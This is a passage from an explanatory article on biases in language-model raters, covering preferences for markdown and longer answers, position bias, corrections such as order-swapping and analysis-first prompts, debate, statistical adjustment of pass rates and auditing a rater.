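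| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.25 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.40 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.10 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.45 | −0.04 |

Soumik calls the preference for markdown "style bias" and considers it the largest bias in the study. To check whether markdown was simply easier to read, Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57 percent of the time. GPT-4o chose it in 53 percent of the same pairs, and the other four raters in 73 to 97 percent. Two readers are very few, especially when one of them designed the study, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97 percent is far higher than their 57 percent.

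The bias nearly disappears on creative writing, where it averaged 0.06 across the five raters, compared with 0.71 on maths and reasoning. Each rater's score for a topic comes from only 20 comparisons of 10 pairs, so individual scores such as GPT-4o's −0.45 are rough. The pattern still makes sense, because bullet points can help a reader follow a calculation but rarely belong in a story. The word "style" may mislead here, since these pairs tested formatting. A rater that ignores bullet points in fiction may still have the preference for ornate prose that Heilig found.

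In the length test, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 short answers with extra detail but no new facts. The shorter versions averaged 64 words and the longer ones 178. Three raters clearly preferred the longer answers. Soumik describes Claude as preferring the shorter ones, but its score of −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one across 50 pairs. That could easily be chance, unless Claude called most of the pairs ties. It is safer to conclude that some raters strongly prefer longer answers and others have little or no such preference.

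Another 25 pairs compared a full answer with the same answer cut to about 40 percent of its length. All five raters chose the full answer at least 88 percent of the time. A rater that always picked the longer text would also do well on this test, so the test is not very informative about the two Geminis and Llama. It is more informative about Claude and GPT-4o, which favoured length only when the longer answer was more complete.

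### Two results on order

Soumik measured position bias by showing raters two copies of the same answer and comparing how often they chose the first and the second. The two rates differed by at most 0.04 for any rater, and Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible. Yang, Hou and Yang seem to find the opposite in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026). (They are not the team that compared equally scored answers to measure self-preference.) They reversed the order of the answers in LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs in which one answer is better and the other is superficially appealing. MiniMax-M2.7, a strong rater, changed its verdict on 14.7 percent of the pairs.

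Both results can be right, because the two studies measure different things. A rater that changes its verdict when the order is reversed has chosen the same position both times. If it does this with the first position on 7 pairs out of 100 and with the second position on another 7, its verdict changes on 14 percent of the pairs, but on average it has no preference for either position.

The tests also use pairs of different texts, because a rater given two identical answers can declare a tie, which hides any preference for a position. When the answers differ, the rater has to compare them, and order can affect a close decision.

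Soumik's own data show this happening. In another part of the study, the same five raters judged 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, first in one order and then in both. When the verdicts in the two orders disagreed, Soumik recorded a tie. The table gives the number of ties under each method, and how far the other verdicts fell:

| Rater | Ties, one order | Ties, both orders | Fall in verdicts for the first answer | Fall in verdicts for the second answer |
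|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | 54 | 34 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 51 | 28 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98 | 131 | 22 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 14 | 67 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 83 | 48 | 30 |

GPT-4o must have given conflicting verdicts on about a sixth of the pairs, a similar rate to MiniMax-M2.7's on LLMBar. In the last two columns, verdicts for the answer shown first fell by 162 across the five raters and verdicts for the other answer fell by 78, so the conflicts weren't evenly balanced. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference between 34 and 8 implies a bias of about 0.065 towards the first position, more than any rater showed with identical texts. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, but that would not favour one position. Position bias is therefore small on average in these raters but not zero, and order still decides many individual verdicts.

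Among the eight raters that Yang and colleagues tested, the more accurate ones were less sensitive to order, with a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy on LLMBar and the share of verdicts that changed. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32 percent of its verdicts, while the four MiniMax models changed between 11.7 and 14.7 percent. Newer models aren't always less sensitive to order, since MiniMax-M2.7, the most recent of the four, changed the most verdicts.

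The same raters also became less sensitive to padding. Padding answers with a fixed, harmless string of text produced a bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

### Swapping, criteria and reasoning

Soumik tested eight corrections against a plain prompt with no correction, and reports four of them in detail:

- Swapping the order, with a tie when the two verdicts disagree.
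- Scoring both answers on five criteria (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning) alongside the verdict.
- Writing a step-by-step analysis before the verdict.
- Combining all three, so that the rater reasons and scores the criteria in both orders.

The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label, averaged over the five raters. MT-Bench contains ordinary chat questions, and LLMBar contains the deliberately misleading pairs.

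| Correction | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 75.5 |
| Swapping the order | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| Scoring criteria | 64.5 | 74.1 |
| Analysis first | 65.7 | 80.1 |
| All three combined | 68.2 | 70.9 |

Swapping the order helps on MT-Bench and hurts on LLMBar, mainly because only MT-Bench includes ties. People called 24 percent of the MT-Bench pairs ties, but without a correction, four of the five model raters did so in only 3 or 4 percent of cases. Swapping produces more ties, and some of them are right. On LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie counts as a mistake.

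If a tie counted as half right instead, swapping would make no difference to accuracy on average, at least for a rater that never declares ties itself. When the two orders give conflicting verdicts, one is right and the other is wrong, so using a single order earns half a point on average, the same as a tie. Swapping therefore identifies the pairs on which the rater's verdict depends on the order and stops either position from having an advantage, but it doesn't make the rater a better judge of the texts. A researcher who only wants to compare two models' win rates can remove the advantage with half as many ratings by choosing at random which model's text comes first in each pair.

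Declaring more ties does not always improve a rater's agreement with people. Without a correction, Claude declared 98 ties on MT-Bench, compared with 97 by people, but it agreed with people only 58.0 percent of the time, less than any other rater. It was evidently declaring ties on the wrong pairs. When it wrote an analysis first, it declared only 14 ties and its agreement rose to 65.2 percent.

The effect of the combined correction also depended heavily on the rater. It raised agreement on MT-Bench by 11.5 points for Claude, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for Llama, but by less than a point for GPT-4o, and it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement by half a point. With 400 pairs, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 4 or 5 points or more.

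Soumik's main practical claim is that a cheap model with the right corrections can beat a leading one. With all three corrections, Flash agreed with people on 71.0 percent of the pairs at about $0.001 per rating, and Claude on 69.5 percent at about $0.015. A fairer claim is that Flash did about as well for much less money, since the difference in agreement is six pairs out of 400 and Flash's result is the highest of many that Soumik compared.

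Scoring by criterion helped little in this study. It raised agreement on MT-Bench by one point on average and lowered Llama's result on LLMBar by 8 points. The rater gave its criterion scores and its verdict in the same reply, and the verdict did not have to follow from the scores, unlike in the criterion-by-criterion vote that cut self-preference by 31.5 percent. The choice of criteria also matters. Completeness and depth of reasoning are sensible criteria for a chatbot's answer, but leaving things out can improve a short story.

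Yang and colleagues tested debate as another remedy. Two raters gave verdicts on a pair of answers and then had up to three rounds to rebut each other. When the small Qwen3-1.7B debated GLM-5.1, a much stronger model, accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. Part of this gain may be an artefact, because the software recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict. The software didn't keep the replies that would show how often this happened.

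Even if the gain from debate is real, it may have occurred only because the weak rater adopted the strong one's judgments. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 reached 89.7 percent accuracy after a debate, but GLM-5.1 had scored 90.0 percent alone. Debates between similar raters changed accuracy by at most 5 points.

### When a correction makes another bias worse

Better agreement with people doesn't mean that the biases have gone. Soumik also measured the preference for markdown and for longer answers under two of the corrections:

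| Rater | Markdown: none | Markdown: combined | Length: none | Length: analysis first | Length: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.74 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +0.73 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.35 | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |

Claude gained the most agreement from the combined correction, but its bias towards markdown grew slightly and it developed a bias towards longer answers. Length bias also rose in GPT-4o, from −0.04 to +0.28, and in Gemini 2.5 Flash, from +0.24 to +0.36. Averaged over all five raters, length bias was 0.18 without a correction, 0.30 with an analysis first and 0.33 with the combined correction. This may be partly because a longer answer gives a rater more to mention in its analysis. Soumik found no correction that reduced length bias in every rater.

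Writing an analysis first did reduce the preference for markdown, from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude. Both figures are still high, so Soumik recommends removing the formatting before rating, or telling the rater to ignore it, but didn't test either method. Removing it should work almost by definition, because the rater would no longer see it. For stories it is also easy and safe, since software can strip out markdown without changing the words.

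No equivalent correction exists for wording, because a story's style is part of what the rater judges. Length is easier to handle if researchers control the texts, since they can ask all the models for stories of the same length or balance the pairs afterwards, as LitBench did.

### Correcting a pass rate with human labels

A researcher can measure a rater's errors and adjust the result to account for them, instead of trying to remove them. This works best when the rater gives a simple verdict, such as pass or fail, and the researcher wants to know what share of a model's texts are good.

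Two error rates are needed, and both come from a sample that people have labelled. Let s be the share of good texts that the rater passes and c the share of bad texts that it rejects. If t is the true share of good texts, the rater will pass

p = t × s + (1 − t) × (1 − c)

because it passes most of the good texts and also, by mistake, some of the bad ones. Solving for t gives

t = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

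Say a rater passes 60 percent of a model's stories, and the labelled sample shows that it passes 90 percent of good stories and rejects 70 percent of bad ones. Then

t = (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

Only half of the stories are good. Out of 100 stories, the rater passes 45 of the 50 good ones and 15 of the 50 bad ones, or 60 in total.

The correction described with panels, which adds the average gap between human and model scores, needs human labels for each new model. The main advantage of this formula is that it can reuse the same two error rates for a model that nobody has labelled. This is also its main weakness, because the rates may differ between generators. Suppose the rater is more lenient with its own family's stories and rejects only 50 percent of the bad ones. If half of the stories are good, it passes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70 percent of them, and the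 formula gives (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 67 percent instead of 50, so the favouritism remains after the correction. Pombal and colleagues found a gap of this kind when GPT-5 checked its own code.

The formula also becomes unstable when a rater can barely tell good texts from bad. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project at the National University of Singapore, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and each model checked the feedback from all 14. The raters recognised over 96 percent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. With s at 0.96 and c at 0.25, the denominator is only 0.21, so a one-point error in the pass rate becomes an error of nearly five points in the corrected rate. If a rater passes everything, as Llama-3.3-70B nearly did with model-written stories, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible.

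Small samples also make the final estimate less precise. If the 70 percent rejection rate in the example came from 50 bad stories, its standard error would be 6.5 points, which alone would give the final estimate a standard error of about 5 points. The formula can even produce impossible results. If the rater had passed only 25 percent of the stories, t would be −8 percent, a sign that the measured error rates don't apply to these texts.

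Despite these limits, correcting for measured errors worked well on the programming feedback. AICET used a more elaborate version, a regression that estimates each rater's two error rates from feedback that people have labelled. The majority vote of all 14 raters misestimated a model's quality by up to 14.8 points. Calling feedback invalid whenever at least four raters objected cut the largest error to 2.8 points, because it made up for the raters' leniency. The regression, calibrated on labelled feedback from five models, cut the largest error to 1.2 points.

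Labelling the feedback from those five models took about 200 hours. People had labelled feedback from only six models, so calibrating on five leaves one to test on at a time. Feedback on a program is also either valid or not, whereas readers often disagree about whether a story is good. With fiction, the formula could at most estimate how many stories a particular group of readers would approve of. It also corrects only the overall share and can't identify which stories the rater got wrong.

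### Auditing a rater

In October 2026, Google published guidance on how to check a rater before relying on it. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises its three steps. Teams should have the rater score the same output several times and see how much the scores vary. They should compare the rater's verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. And they should use more than one rater, either giving each criterion to a separate rater or having at least two different models score the same output.

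Correcting for chance matters most when nearly all the outputs are good. If 90 percent of the outputs are valid, a rater with the error rates from Singapore will be right 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 89 percent of the time. But it passes 94 percent of all outputs, so chance agreement is already 85 percent, and kappa is only about 0.25.

Giving each criterion to a separate rater is meant to prevent a halo effect, in which polished writing or neat formatting raises the scores for unrelated qualities. This may help, but it doesn't make a lenient rater strict. In the study by Tutone and colleagues, Llama scored each dimension separately and its scores still hit the ceiling of the scale. Lagonsin also reports Google's view that consensus between models can reveal a decline in quality without immediate human review. That is only partly true, since two models with the same biases will agree on the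 same mistakes.

Repeating a rating in the same order can't reveal sensitivity to order, so an audit also needs tests that change the input. Yang and colleagues recommend reversing each pair and padding some of the answers. They also want reports to state how many verdicts the software could read and what it did with the rest, because recording "A" by default can look like a preference for the first position. For a rater of fiction, it would also be useful to mix a few passages of newly written literary nonsense with coherent stories and see where the rater ranks them.
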